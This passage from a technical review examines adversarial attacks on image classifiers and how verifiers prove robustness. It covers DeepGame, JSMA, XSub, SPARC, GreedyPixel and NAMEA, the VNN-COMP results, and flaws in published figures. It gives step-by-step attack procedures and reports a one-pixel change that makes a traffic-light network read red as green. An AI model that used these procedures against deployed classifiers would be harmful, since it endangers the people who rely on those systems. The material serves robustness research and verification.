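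The groups have almost no influence on the A* search. In Wu and colleagues' pseudocode, each expansion goes through every dimension of every group. Expanding the handwritten 4 therefore produces the same 1,568 images whether the groups come from attribution scores, SIFT or a random draw. A* computes a value for each image separately and keeps no averages for groups. At most, the grouping affects the order in which the program handles images with equal values.

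### The 2018 comparison

In 2018 Wu and colleagues compared DeepGame with five other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a ten-minute limit. They included only images that the networks had classified correctly, because some tools count an existing error as an adversarial example at distance zero. DeepGame used score-based groups and A* with the enlarged estimate. The table gives the mean number of changed pixels and the mean time. On CIFAR-10, changing all three colour channels of a pixel counts as one change.

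| Tool | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

On MNIST, DeepGame changed the fewest pixels. L0-TRE changed 78% more but was 24 times faster. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed slightly fewer pixels than DeepGame and was 20 times faster.

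Much of L0-TRE's speed comes from batching its queries on a graphics processor. Ruan and colleagues report that this makes it 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times on CIFAR-10. At those ratios, the same searches would take about 6.5 and 23 seconds without a graphics processor, longer than DeepGame took on a machine that had one.

The networks were small, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, well below the accuracy of the undefended model on the RobustBench leaderboard. The distances are therefore weak evidence about current classifiers.

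The table also says little about guides, because the tools differ in how they search as well as in what guides them:

| Tool | Guide | Search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | Single-pixel scores, cut into groups | A* with an enlarged estimate |
| CW | Gradients | Numerical optimisation |
| L0-TRE | Single-pixel scores, as an order | Change pixels in order, then undo unnecessary changes |
| DLV | SIFT | Monte Carlo tree search |
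| SafeCV | SIFT | Monte Carlo tree search |
| JSMA | Saliency map from gradients | Change the highest-scoring pixels first |

DeepGame and L0-TRE are the most useful pair to compare because they use the same kind of score. In this test, L0-TRE used a step of 0.5, so it tried two values for each pixel and needed 1,568 altered copies to score a digit. A single A* expansion produces the same number. L0-TRE does this only once, whereas DeepGame tries all the moves again after each change. To reach an adversarial example six changes away, DeepGame needs at least six expansions, and six expansions produce up to 9,408 altered images.

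The repeated checks can reveal a pixel that matters only after another has changed, such as pixel 16 in the 4 × 4 example. This probably explains much of DeepGame's advantage on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where fewer than three changes are usually enough, checking again helps less. Both explanations concern the search, and the A* pseudocode suggests DeepGame would have done about as well with random groups.

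The tools also had different limits, 30 changes for DeepGame and 100 for L0-TRE. The averages cover only the adversarial examples that the tools produced, and Wu and colleagues give no success rates, so failures on difficult images could improve a tool's average. DeepGame's results on MNIST have a mean of 6.11 and a standard deviation of only 2.48, which suggests that few came near its limit, but the number of failures is unknown.

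JSMA had a harder task than the others because it is a targeted attack, and Wu and colleagues aimed it at every incorrect class instead of accepting whichever was easiest to reach. Unless they kept only the best result for each image, this alone would raise its average.

SafeCV's figures show how much such results depend on the set-up. Wicker and colleagues reported an average of 14.1 for their tool on MNIST, about half the later figure of 27.96. They used 1,000 randomly chosen images and allowed a minute for each, whereas the later runs averaged 12 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the earlier average of 9 counts input dimensions and the later average of 9.19 counts pixels, so the 9 could represent as few as three pixels. Ruan and colleagues found L0-TRE to be 357 times faster than SafeCV on MNIST, but the times in the table above imply a factor of 73.

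Wu and colleagues don't report any comparison of runs that differ only in how the groups are chosen, such as by score or at random. DeepGame's Monte Carlo tree search would suit such a test because it pools results by group.

### The traffic-light test

Wicker and colleagues also tested SafeCV on the winning network from the Nexar traffic light challenge, which used more than 18,000 photographs from dashboard cameras. The network labels a photograph red, green or "null" (no traffic light), and its accuracy was above 90%. Each photograph has 112 × 112 pixels and three colour channels, or 37,632 input dimensions. Over 1,000 photographs, SafeCV changed the network's answer by altering 4.85 dimensions on average, in about 0.3 seconds per photograph. Each move sets all the colour channels of one pixel to their highest or lowest value, so 4.85 dimensions usually means one or two pixels.

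The goal of a second, targeted test was to make the network label photographs "green". This succeeded on all 500 photographs that the network had not already labelled green, with an average of 3.23 changed dimensions. For one photograph of a red light, changing a single pixel made the network label it "green" with 90% confidence.

Wu and colleagues repeat these figures in their account of DeepGame, but the original test used SIFT and Monte Carlo tree search, so it provides no evidence about groups based on attribution scores. The average of 4.85 may also be somewhat low. Wicker and colleagues do not mention excluding photographs that the network already misclassified, and at 90% accuracy these could number about 100 out of 1,000. Any that were counted as adversarial examples at distance zero would lower the average.

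The network is still clearly fragile, but it is unclear how much the guide helps the search. For many of the photographs, SafeCV needed only eight simulated games to find a single pixel that changed the network's answer. Success after so few attempts suggests that such pixels are common in these images, so choosing pixels at random might work nearly as well.

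## Can a search by groups prove that an input is safe?

Suppose DeepGame searches the handwritten 4 for ten minutes and finds no adversarial example. There may be none within the distance limit, or the search may have stopped too early. Even a search that finishes tries only the images its steps can reach, and the classifier may misclassify an image between them.

The black-box tool SobolBox treats some failed searches as proofs. It samples points spread evenly over the allowed inputs, refines the most promising ones, and reports "safe" if the outputs it has found rule out a violation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports SobolBox's results in an annual contest for programs that verify neural networks. On 21 questions about image generators, SobolBox found ten violations and gave two wrong answers.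 The two leading tools each found twelve, so SobolBox probably answered "safe" on two questions where a violation existed.

A proof has to cover every image within the limit, including those the search never tried.

### From a grid to every image

The A* estimate described above relies on Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast a classifier's confidence can change. If class c has the constant K_c, then for any two images x and x′

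|N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| ≤ K_c · ‖x′ − x‖,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between them. Wu and colleagues use this cap to extend results from a finite grid to all the images in between.

The grid consists of the images in which every pixel differs from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ. Any other image is at most half a grid cell's diagonal from the nearest grid point. Under L2, the diagonal for n input dimensions is D = √n · τ.

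Let g(y) be the margin at a grid point y, the gap between the highest confidence and the runner-up. Moving half a diagonal away from y lowers the winner's confidence by at most K_w · D/2 and raises a rival's by at most K_r · D/2. The answer stays the same as long as these two changes together don't exceed the margin, which gives the condition

D ≤ 2g(y) / (K_w + K_r),

where K_r is the largest constant among the rivals. The condition must hold at every grid point within the distance limit. If it does, and the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at distance r, then the maximum safe radius lies between r − D/2 and r. The error is at most D/2.

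For the handwritten 4, √784 = 28, so D = 28τ. If the margin is 0.5 everywhere and both constants are 1, the condition becomes 28τ ≤ 0.5, so the step τ can be at most 1/56, or about 0.018. The error is at most 0.25.

At this step, each pixel has 57 possible values between black and white, so the full grid has 57⁷⁸⁴ points, a number with 1,377 digits. A distance limit removes many of these points, but Wu and colleagues prove that the time to solve the game still grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

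The estimate that A* uses already guarantees that no adversarial example lies within 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 of the original image. This takes one query, on the original image, and the two constants. Because the grid's error is also 0.25, searching the grid improves on this guarantee only if no grid point within 0.5 of the original image is adversarial. Those grid points include every image made by moving some of the pixels one step and leaving the rest unchanged, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ ways to choose which pixels move.

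Another difficulty is that Wu and colleagues assume the searcher knows the constants. They describe their approach as mainly black-box, but some of the tools they suggest for estimating the constants need the network's weights. Queries alone cannot establish a cap on how steeply the output changes, because a steeper change than any seen so far may lie elsewhere. A cap that is too high is still valid but makes the proof harder. If the constants were 10 instead of 1, the largest permitted step would fall to about 0.0018, and the guarantee from the original image would shrink from 0.25 to 0.025.

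The grid argument does not work for L0 distance, which counts changed pixels. An image between grid points can differ slightly from the nearest grid point in all 784 pixels, so its L0 distance from that point can be 784 however fine the grid is. The 2018 comparison of DeepGame with five other tools used L0, so its results have no such guarantee.

### The condition near a decision boundary

The worked example assumed a margin of 0.5 at every grid point. Real margins vary and fall to zero on a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest confidence.

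If there is an adversarial example within the limit, a decision boundary must run between it and the original image. The margin is zero at every image on this boundary. In the example, the nearest grid point is at most 0.25 away and the margin grows by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the margin at that grid point is at most 0.5. The condition requires at least 0.5, so it can hold only if the boundary image lies exactly in the centre of a cell and the confidences change at the maximum rate all the way to the grid point. A boundary cuts through the cells and can't consist only of their centres, so the condition must fail at some grid point.

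A finer grid doesn't help, because halving τ halves both the margin that the condition requires and the largest margin possible at a grid point next to the boundary. The condition therefore fails whenever an adversarial example exists within the limit, which is when a searcher would want to know how far the measured distance could be from the true one.

The condition can still hold in a smaller neighbourhood that does not reach the boundary, which proves that this neighbourhood is safe. As the neighbourhood gets closer to the boundary, the margins shrink and the grid has to be finer.

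### Lower bounds from A*

DeepGame uses A* with an admissible estimate, one that is never too high, to compute a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. Even if this search stops before finding an adversarial example, it has ruled out the nearest part of the grid.

DeepGame tracks its search by depth, the number of steps taken from the original image. After exploring all images up to some depth, it records the distance at that depth as the lower bound. Wu and colleagues say that all images at the same depth are equally far from the original. This is true under L1, the sum of all changes, if no step reverses an earlier one. Under L2, two steps of size τ on one pixel give a distance of 2τ, while one step on each of two pixels gives 1.41τ, so a safe L2 bound has to use the smaller figure.

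The bound also covers only grid points. Extending it to all images means subtracting D/2, which is 14τ for an MNIST digit. Under L2, changing 196 pixels by one step each moves an image a distance of 14τ. Clearing the grid by depth therefore gives a positive bound for all images only after the search has covered every combination of up to 196 steps, however small τ is.

For the MNIST image of a 4 on which Monte Carlo tree search reached an L2 distance of 2.84, A* gave a lower bound of 0.012, within which Wu and colleagues describe the image as absolutely safe. If this bound is a distance on the grid, subtracting 14τ would leave no safe distance after any feasible search. The bound guarantees safety for all images within that distance only if it comes from the Lipschitz estimate for the original image, which requires no search.

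Even if the lower bound of 0.012 is correct, it is a very small radius. A stored image has 256 grey levels, and the radius allows a change of three levels in one pixel or of one level in each of nine pixels. The upper bound is about 237 times as large, and the nearest adversarial example could be almost anywhere between the two. Narrowing the gap is slow, because the first A* rounds take minutes but later ones can take hours as the tree grows.

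In a test on the same image, the gap between the bounds widened as the search was allowed to change more pixels. Wu and colleagues divided the image into ten groups by score and let the search change pixels in two of them, then in more, up to all ten, adding the smaller groups first. Each run had ten rounds of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A*. The original image has up to 1,568 neighbours on the grid, so 1,000 rounds of A* probably reach little beyond single changes.

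### Robustness of single groups

Groups matter more for a narrower question, which is how far an attacker has to go when someone else chooses the group. Wu and colleagues call the answer feature robustness. It is the value of the competitive game, in which Player I picks groups to hinder Player II. From an image x, this value is

F(x) = max over groups P of min over x′ of [‖x − x′‖ + F(x′)],

where x′ differs from x only inside P, and F is 0 once the image is adversarial. If no change inside a group works within the limit d, its value counts as slightly more than d.

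A simpler version keeps the same group throughout. In the photograph with the cat, an attack confined to one group needs 3 pixel changes in the sky, 4 in the trees, 3 in the cat or 5 in the grass. The feature robustness is the largest of these, 5, while the maximum safe radius is 2. An attacker who may change seven pixels can therefore succeed in any group.

Feature robustness is never smaller than the maximum safe radius, and the two are equal if the whole image is one group. It is of little use for judging safety against a real attacker, who will not limit changes to one group, such as the grass, but it would matter to a designer who could prevent changes outside that group.

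DeepGame bounds feature robustness from below with alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for two-player games that skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the search has finished with the grass and found that an adversarial example there takes five changes. If it then finds one in the sky that takes three, the value of the sky is at most 3. Player I would never prefer the sky to the grass, so the search can skip the rest of the sky.

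The amount of work saved depends on the order of the groups. If the search starts with the sky, it cannot abandon the trees or the grass early, because both are harder to attack than the sky. A searcher with attribution scores should therefore start with the lowest-scoring groups, the reverse of the usual order for finding an adversarial example.

To finish with a group, the search must rule out every smaller set of changes inside it. If a group contains 78 pixels of the handwritten 4 and each pixel can take one new value, there are about 1.5 million ways to change up to four of them, compared with 15.7 billion for the whole image. A computer can check all 1.5 million of the group's combinations.

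But proving that each group is safe on its own doesn't prove that the image is safe. In the 4 × 4 example above, proving all four groups safe covers 24 of the 120 pairs of pixels and leaves 96 unchecked, including the pair that fools the classifier.

Wu and colleagues ran the competitive game on two images, each divided into ten groups by score. The first was a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. Changing a single input dimension was enough to cause an error in each of the three highest-scoring groups (1, 2 and 3). Over three rounds, the upper bound on feature robustness fell from an L2 distance of 2.38 to 1.94 and then 1.75, while the group that looked hardest to attack changed from group 4 to group 8 and then group 9. They give the lower bound as 0.48 in one place, but elsewhere they put the bound for group 4 alone at 0.56.

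The weakness of the first three groups is unsurprising, because a pixel that can change the answer by itself usually has a high single-pixel score.

The second image was a "speed limit 70" traffic sign. Alpha-beta pruning found single-pixel adversarial examples in each of groups 1 to 5; in group 1, an L1 distance of 0.79 was enough. Wu and colleagues conclude that Player I wins because Monte Carlo tree search found at least one robust group. That search plays random games, so it can show that a group is fragile, but unless the search tree was complete, a "robust" result means only that it found no adversarial example in that group.

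### What verifiers can prove now

Current verifiers usually work with ranges instead of single images. They start from all the inputs allowed by the limit and compute, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If the correct class has the highest score throughout this range, the input is safe.

Interval analysis tends to produce ranges that are too wide. Suppose a network computes y = a − b, where a and b both equal the input x, and x can be anything from 0 to 1. The output is always 0. Plain interval analysis uses only the ranges of a and b, which are both 0 to 1, so it gives y a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and analysing each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that also keeps equations such as a = x and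 b = x, which would give y = 0 immediately. The paper reports that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than tools based on constraint solvers.

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest, bounds each output by linear functions of the inputs. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The table shows its results on four sets of questions.

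| Set of questions | Input dimensions | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA, small images | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Three tools solved all the ACAS Xu questions, each within 116 seconds. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and others never finished. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the questions within 100 seconds each, for networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The organisers had removed the easiest images from this set, so the share for ordinary images would be higher.

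The last set uses networks trained to be easier to verify. Two of them classify CIFAR-10 photographs under the L∞ limit of 8/255. The better one classifies 57.19% of the unchanged test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it stays correct throughout the permitted range on 35.49%. The RobustBench leader, a different network, scores 73.71% under attack at the same limit. That score is an upper bound on the leader's robust accuracy, whereas the proven share is a lower bound on the first network's, which a stronger verifier could raise. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification questions were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

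A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for verifiers.

### Scores that guide a proof

Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes to check, but for an MNIST digit, with its 784 pixels, it gives 2⁷⁸⁴. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which builds on ReluVal, notes that the efficiency of splitting falls drastically as the number of inputs grows. A verifier can instead split on neurons. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so the verifier can treat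 the two cases separately. PyRAT, third in the 2026 contest, splits inputs on small networks and ReLU neurons on larger ones.

When a verifier can split only a few inputs, the choice of inputs matters. PyRAT chooses them using rules such as ReCIPH ("relational coefficients for input partitioning heuristic"). Like the guides used in attacks, these rules direct limited computation to the inputs where it should help most.

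The clearest test of scores in a proof comes from VeriX, which looks for a small set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees the classifier's answer even when all the others change within a limit. VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the answer is still guaranteed if this pixel can change along with those already free to change. If so, it leaves the pixel free, and otherwise it keeps the pixel fixed.

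The order in which pixels are released affects the result, because releasing one pixel can make it impossible to release another later. *VeriX* (2022) compares random orders with an order based on sensitivity, a score for how strongly each pixel affects the output. On the first ten MNIST test images, with 100 random orders for each, the sensitivity order almost always produced a smaller fixed set, often much smaller. A smaller fixed set means that VeriX proved more pixels safe to change together.

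Unlike the 2018 comparison of attack tools, this test changes only the guide. It covers ten small images and measures the size of the set, so it does not show that sensitivity makes proofs faster or adversarial examples easier to find.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) computes the scores from the ranges that a verifier propagates through the network, which gives better orders and smaller sets. It also tests pixels in batches, using binary search to save time and a variant of the QuickXplain algorithm to reduce both the time and the size of the set.

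VeriX proves that a group of pixels is safe, and it builds the group during the proof instead of taking it from a ranking. As with feature robustness, an attacker who can also change the fixed pixels may still find an adversarial example.

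## How do attacks on images use scores taken from a model?

An attack needs only one adversarial example, so it can use scores that are too unreliable for a proof. Attackers get these scores from the target model's gradients, explanations that a service returns with its answers, the target's answers to partly hidden images, or a surrogate model. The source of the scores determines who can carry out the attack and how many queries it uses before the first attempt.

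### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the attack now known as the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). This white-box attack tries to make the model output a chosen wrong class t. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every model output with respect to every input, so for an MNIST digit it has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries.

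JSMA uses two numbers for each pixel i. The first is how fast the output for the target class rises as the pixel gets lighter, and the second is how fast the outputs for all the other classes rise in total:

aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and bᵢ = Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The score of the pixel is

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise.

In a JSMA map, a pixel scores highly if lightening it strengthens the target class and weakens the others. For a handwritten 4, a JSMA map with target class 9 shows which pixels would help turn the answer into "9", while an ordinary saliency map shows which pixels contribute to the answer "4".

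Few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs, adding up a and b over the two pixels. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which neither pixel qualifies alone:

| Pixels lightened | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
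2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to white and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now answers t, or if the limit on changed pixels has been reached.

This search is greedy because it takes the best pair at each step and never undoes a change. The scores reflect the changes already made, unlike a ranking computed once.

The outputs F come from the last layer before the network converts them into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues found that the conversion produces extreme derivatives. Using probabilities would also make the second condition redundant, because probabilities always add up to 1. This means b would equal −a, and the score would be a² whenever a is positive.

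Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small digit classifier, by trying to make it assign each of 30,000 MNIST images to each of the nine wrong classes, which took 270,000 attempts. When the attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% of attempts succeeded. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784, which is close to JSMA's average in the 2018 comparison. Each took less than a second. Images that LeNet already misclassified can have inflated the success rate only slightly, because LeNet already assigned each of them to the target class in just one of its nine attempts. Darkening pixels instead of lightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts.

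Turning 32 pixels white is easy to see, so the team also asked people to read the altered digits. People named the digit correctly 95.3% of the time when the image was unaltered, 90% when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% when more had changed.

JSMA scores pairs of input dimensions, which limits it to small images. A photograph with 150,528 dimensions has about 11.3 billion pairs, and the scores change at every step.

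Later white-box attacks use saliency maps in a way that scales better. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, add a map to projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes all input dimensions at once in many small gradient steps. Their version adds the penalty

50 · ‖p ⊙ (1 − Ψ)‖₂

to the attack's objective, where p is the change to the image and Ψ is the saliency map, scaled from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two pixel by pixel. A change costs nothing where Ψ is 1 and most where it is 0, so the map works as a soft mask. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, this cut the size of the change by 56.5% on average, while the network's confidence in the wrong class stayed at 99.99%. However, the comparison was with ordinary PGD, which has no reason to keep its changes smaller than the limit. Some of the reduction may therefore come from having a penalty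 at all, and a random map might achieve part of it.

### Explanations returned with the answer

Some services return an explanation with each prediction to show users what the prediction was based on. Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, use these explanations to attack the model. The attack is grey-box in the terms used here, because the attacker receives attribution scores as well as predictions, though they describe it as black-box.

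XSub works as follows:

1. Get the classifier's answer and the attribution scores for the image.
2. Choose another class at random and get the scores for several images of that class.
3. Keep the image whose top pixel has the highest score. Vu and colleagues call it the golden sample.
4. Replace the K highest-scoring pixels of the original with the K highest-scoring pixels of the golden sample, the top pixel with the top pixel and so on.

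In symbols, the altered image is

x′ = x − αδₓ + βδ_G,

where δₓ contains the values of the original's top K pixels and δ_G those of the golden sample's, with zeros everywhere else. The multipliers α and β control the strength of the replacement, and α = β = 1 is meant to give a plain swap.

The tests covered a small network for CIFAR-10 with 82% accuracy and a larger one for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 88%. With α = 100 and β = 1, changing a single pixel fooled the CIFAR-10 network 79.62% of the time and the Imagenette network about 80% of the time. With α = β = 1, the CIFAR-10 rate was 10.30%.

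The large multiplier produces values that no image can contain. On the scale from 0 to 1, subtracting 100 times its own value from a pixel of 0.5 leaves −49.5. Vu and colleagues also rescale the pixel values before feeding them to the network, but the result is far out of range on either scale, and they describe no step that brings it back into range. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file could not send such a pixel, so the 10.30% is the better guide to what swapping one real pixel achieves.

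XSub works better when it swaps more pixels. With K = 90, α = 1 and β = 3, it fooled the CIFAR-10 network 96.01% of the time. K = 90 is about 9% of the image's pixels, and the changes are visible from about K = 30.

Vu and colleagues say that they used only correctly classified images, 9,806 of them for CIFAR-10. But a network with 82% accuracy would correctly classify only about 8,200 of that data set's 10,000 test images. The paper also reports no runs that replace randomly chosen pixels, so it is unknown how much the scores contribute, because a value of −49.5 might fool the network almost anywhere in the image.

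Vu and colleagues say that XSub needs a constant number of queries but do not give the number. The claim is plausible because the attack builds one altered image and never adjusts it in response to the classifier's answer. The attack also treats each explanation as a single request. The explanations in the tests came from SHAP's DeepExplainer, which needs the network's weights because it passes contributions back through the layers. A service could run DeepExplainer for its users, but an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers could not.

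### Random masks

An attacker who receives confidences but no explanations can estimate attribution scores by querying the target. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) does this with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the classifier's confidence. RISE resembles LIME but averages the confidences instead of fitting a linear model to them.

SPARC first divides the image into superpixels using QuickShift, a standard segmentation program. It then makes N copies, each with a random set of superpixels hidden. The score of superpixel k is approximately the classifier's average confidence over the copies that show it:

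S(k) ≈ [1 / (N · p)] × Σᵢ f(xᵢ) Mᵢ(k),

where f(xᵢ) is the confidence for copy i, Mᵢ(k) is 1 if the copy shows superpixel k and 0 if not, and p is the chance that a superpixel is visible.

The scores then determine the order and size of the changes. SPARC limits the sum of all changes to 20 and divides this budget among the superpixels in proportion to their scores. All pixels in a superpixel change by the same amount, so a superpixel with 10% of the total score and 1,000 pixels gets 20 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.002 per pixel, about half a grey level. The attack changes about 5% of the superpixels at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, until the classifier makes an error. If this fails, the attack uses the scores as a mask and makes stronger changes to only the top 5%.

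The second phase probably makes much of the change to the image. Even if one superpixel of 1,000 pixels received the whole first budget in all three colour channels, the L2 distance would be only about 1.1. The reported average is 2.622, which the first phase could reach only with much smaller superpixels.

Ho and colleagues tested SPARC on 1,000 photographs that Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, had classified correctly. The table compares the untargeted results with those of three attacks that do not use attribution scores.

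| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.622 |
| EigenBA | 98.6% | 383 | 3.622 |
| SimBA | 99.0% | 1,433 | 3.958 |
| Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 5.0 |

Three earlier attacks based on superpixels succeeded on 67.4% to 87.5% of the photographs.

The success rates are not quite comparable, because SPARC could use an L2 distance of up to 20, while Square Attack's average of exactly 5.0 suggests that its limit was 5. SPARC could therefore make large changes to the most difficult images and still have a low average distance. Ho and colleagues do not report a version that takes the superpixels in random order, so the results do not separate the effect of the scores from the effects of the superpixels, the budget and the second phase.

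SPARC did less well in a targeted test, where it succeeded on 65.7% of the images with an average of 1,614 queries. BABIES-DCT, which changes the image's frequencies instead of its regions, succeeded on 99.2%, though it used 9,429 queries and made much larger changes.

### Gradients from a surrogate

A surrogate model can supply scores without any queries to the target. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, use one to decide the order in which to change the pixels, and then use the target's answers to decide how to change each one:

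1. On the surrogate, compute the gradient of the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival.
2. Add up the absolute gradients of each pixel's three colour channels and sort the pixels from the largest total to the smallest.
3. Take the next pixel in the order. Try moving each channel up or down by the full L∞ limit, which gives 2³ = 8 versions, and send all eight to the target.
4. Keep the version with the smallest margin if it improves on the current image. Otherwise leave the pixel alone.
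5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target makes an error or the query budget runs out.

A poor surrogate can only slow this attack down. If the surrogate highly ranks a pixel that doesn't matter to the target, GreedyPixel uses eight queries on it and then moves to the next pixel.

GreedyPixel uses eight queries per pixel, so one pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on a 224 × 224 photograph. With an L∞ limit of 4/255 and a budget of 20,000 queries, it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on all 1,000 test images, averaging 1,997 queries. The same budget covers only 5% of the pixels in a photograph. The attack succeeded on 60.0% of the ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50 and on 37.8% against a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget to 100,000 queries, the success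 rate against ResNet-50 rose to 98.1%.

They also ran the attack with different orders and everything else unchanged:

| Order of the pixels | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, queries | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 2,220 | 54.9% | 14,149 |
| Surrogate's gradients | 100% | 1,997 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| Target's own gradients | 100% | 1,510 | 86.1% | 7,826 |

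The tests of XSub and SPARC lacked this controlled comparison. The surrogate's scores saved only 10% of the queries on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. Two other surrogates gave similar results on ImageNet, with success rates of 59.2% and 57.6%. The target's own gradients helped much more, so most of the possible benefit is lost when the scores come from a different model.

A further test on CIFAR-10 used scores as a mask, so that GreedyPixel could change only the highest-ranked pixels. Limiting it to the top 10% of the surrogate's ranking cut its success rate from 100% to 29.9%. The rate was 86.1% with the top 30% and 97.6% with the top half. Even with the target's own gradients, the success rate for the top 10% was only 50.3%. For many images, therefore, the search could find an adversarial example only by changing lower-ranked pixels.

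JSMA recomputes its scores after every change, but recomputing scores during the attack made GreedyPixel less successful. When Wang and colleagues updated the surrogate's ranking after every 100 pixels and started again from the top, the success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to 40.0%. JSMA removes changed pixels from its search, whereas GreedyPixel can return to them and use up more of its budget.

Wang and colleagues argue, without testing it, that ranking regions would usually be less efficient than ranking pixels, because the attack would have to work through every pixel in a region before moving to the next. This argument applies to attacks like GreedyPixel, which choose each pixel's change separately, but not to SPARC, which changes a whole superpixel at once.

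A surrogate can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs to estimate the target's gradient. ECLIPSE, the attack in *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco and colleagues, 2025), uses a saliency map computed on a surrogate and estimates the target's gradient only in the areas the map marks as relevant. If those areas cover a tenth of a 224 × 224 photograph, nudging each dimension inside them takes about 15,000 queries instead of more than 150,000. ECLIPSE saves further queries by spreading each estimate to neighbouring pixels, on the assumption that the gradient changes smoothly.

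### Attacks that never query the target

Transfer attacks build the adversarial example entirely on surrogates. Several try to disturb the parts of the image that a surrogate relies on, since other models may rely on the same parts. These parts are called the model's "attention" in the papers, and are usually found with Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM takes a late layer, which contains many small grids of activations. It weights each grid by the gradient of the class's output with respect to the grid's activations, averaged over the grid. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The map is coarse because the grids are small. In ResNet they are 7 × 7 for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, as Jalwana and colleagues note, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

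Disturbing the high-scoring areas works best if the surrogate and the target use the same areas. To test this, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used noise to replace the areas that scored highly for ResNet-18, a convolutional network (*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*). Convolutional networks build up their answers from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by less than 10% for vision transformers. An attack aimed only at the high-scoring areas of a convolutional network may therefore miss what a transformer uses.

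Their attack, NAMEA, uses surrogates of both kinds and also attacks the areas with low scores. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a surrogate at random, compute the gradient of its loss, and take a small step that increases the loss. Repeat this with the other surrogates.
2. Return to the image from the start of the round. Choose a surrogate, replace its high-scoring areas with random noise, and compute the gradient on what remains. Take a step and repeat as before.
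3. Add the final gradients from steps 1 and 2, using the second one only outside the high-scoring areas.
4. Move every input dimension one step in the direction given by the sum, and cut back any change that exceeds the L∞ limit.

In step 2, the noise forces the surrogate to rely on parts of the image that it normally uses less, and another model may use those parts more. In this step, NAMEA also strengthens the gradients that Zou and colleagues expect to transfer best.

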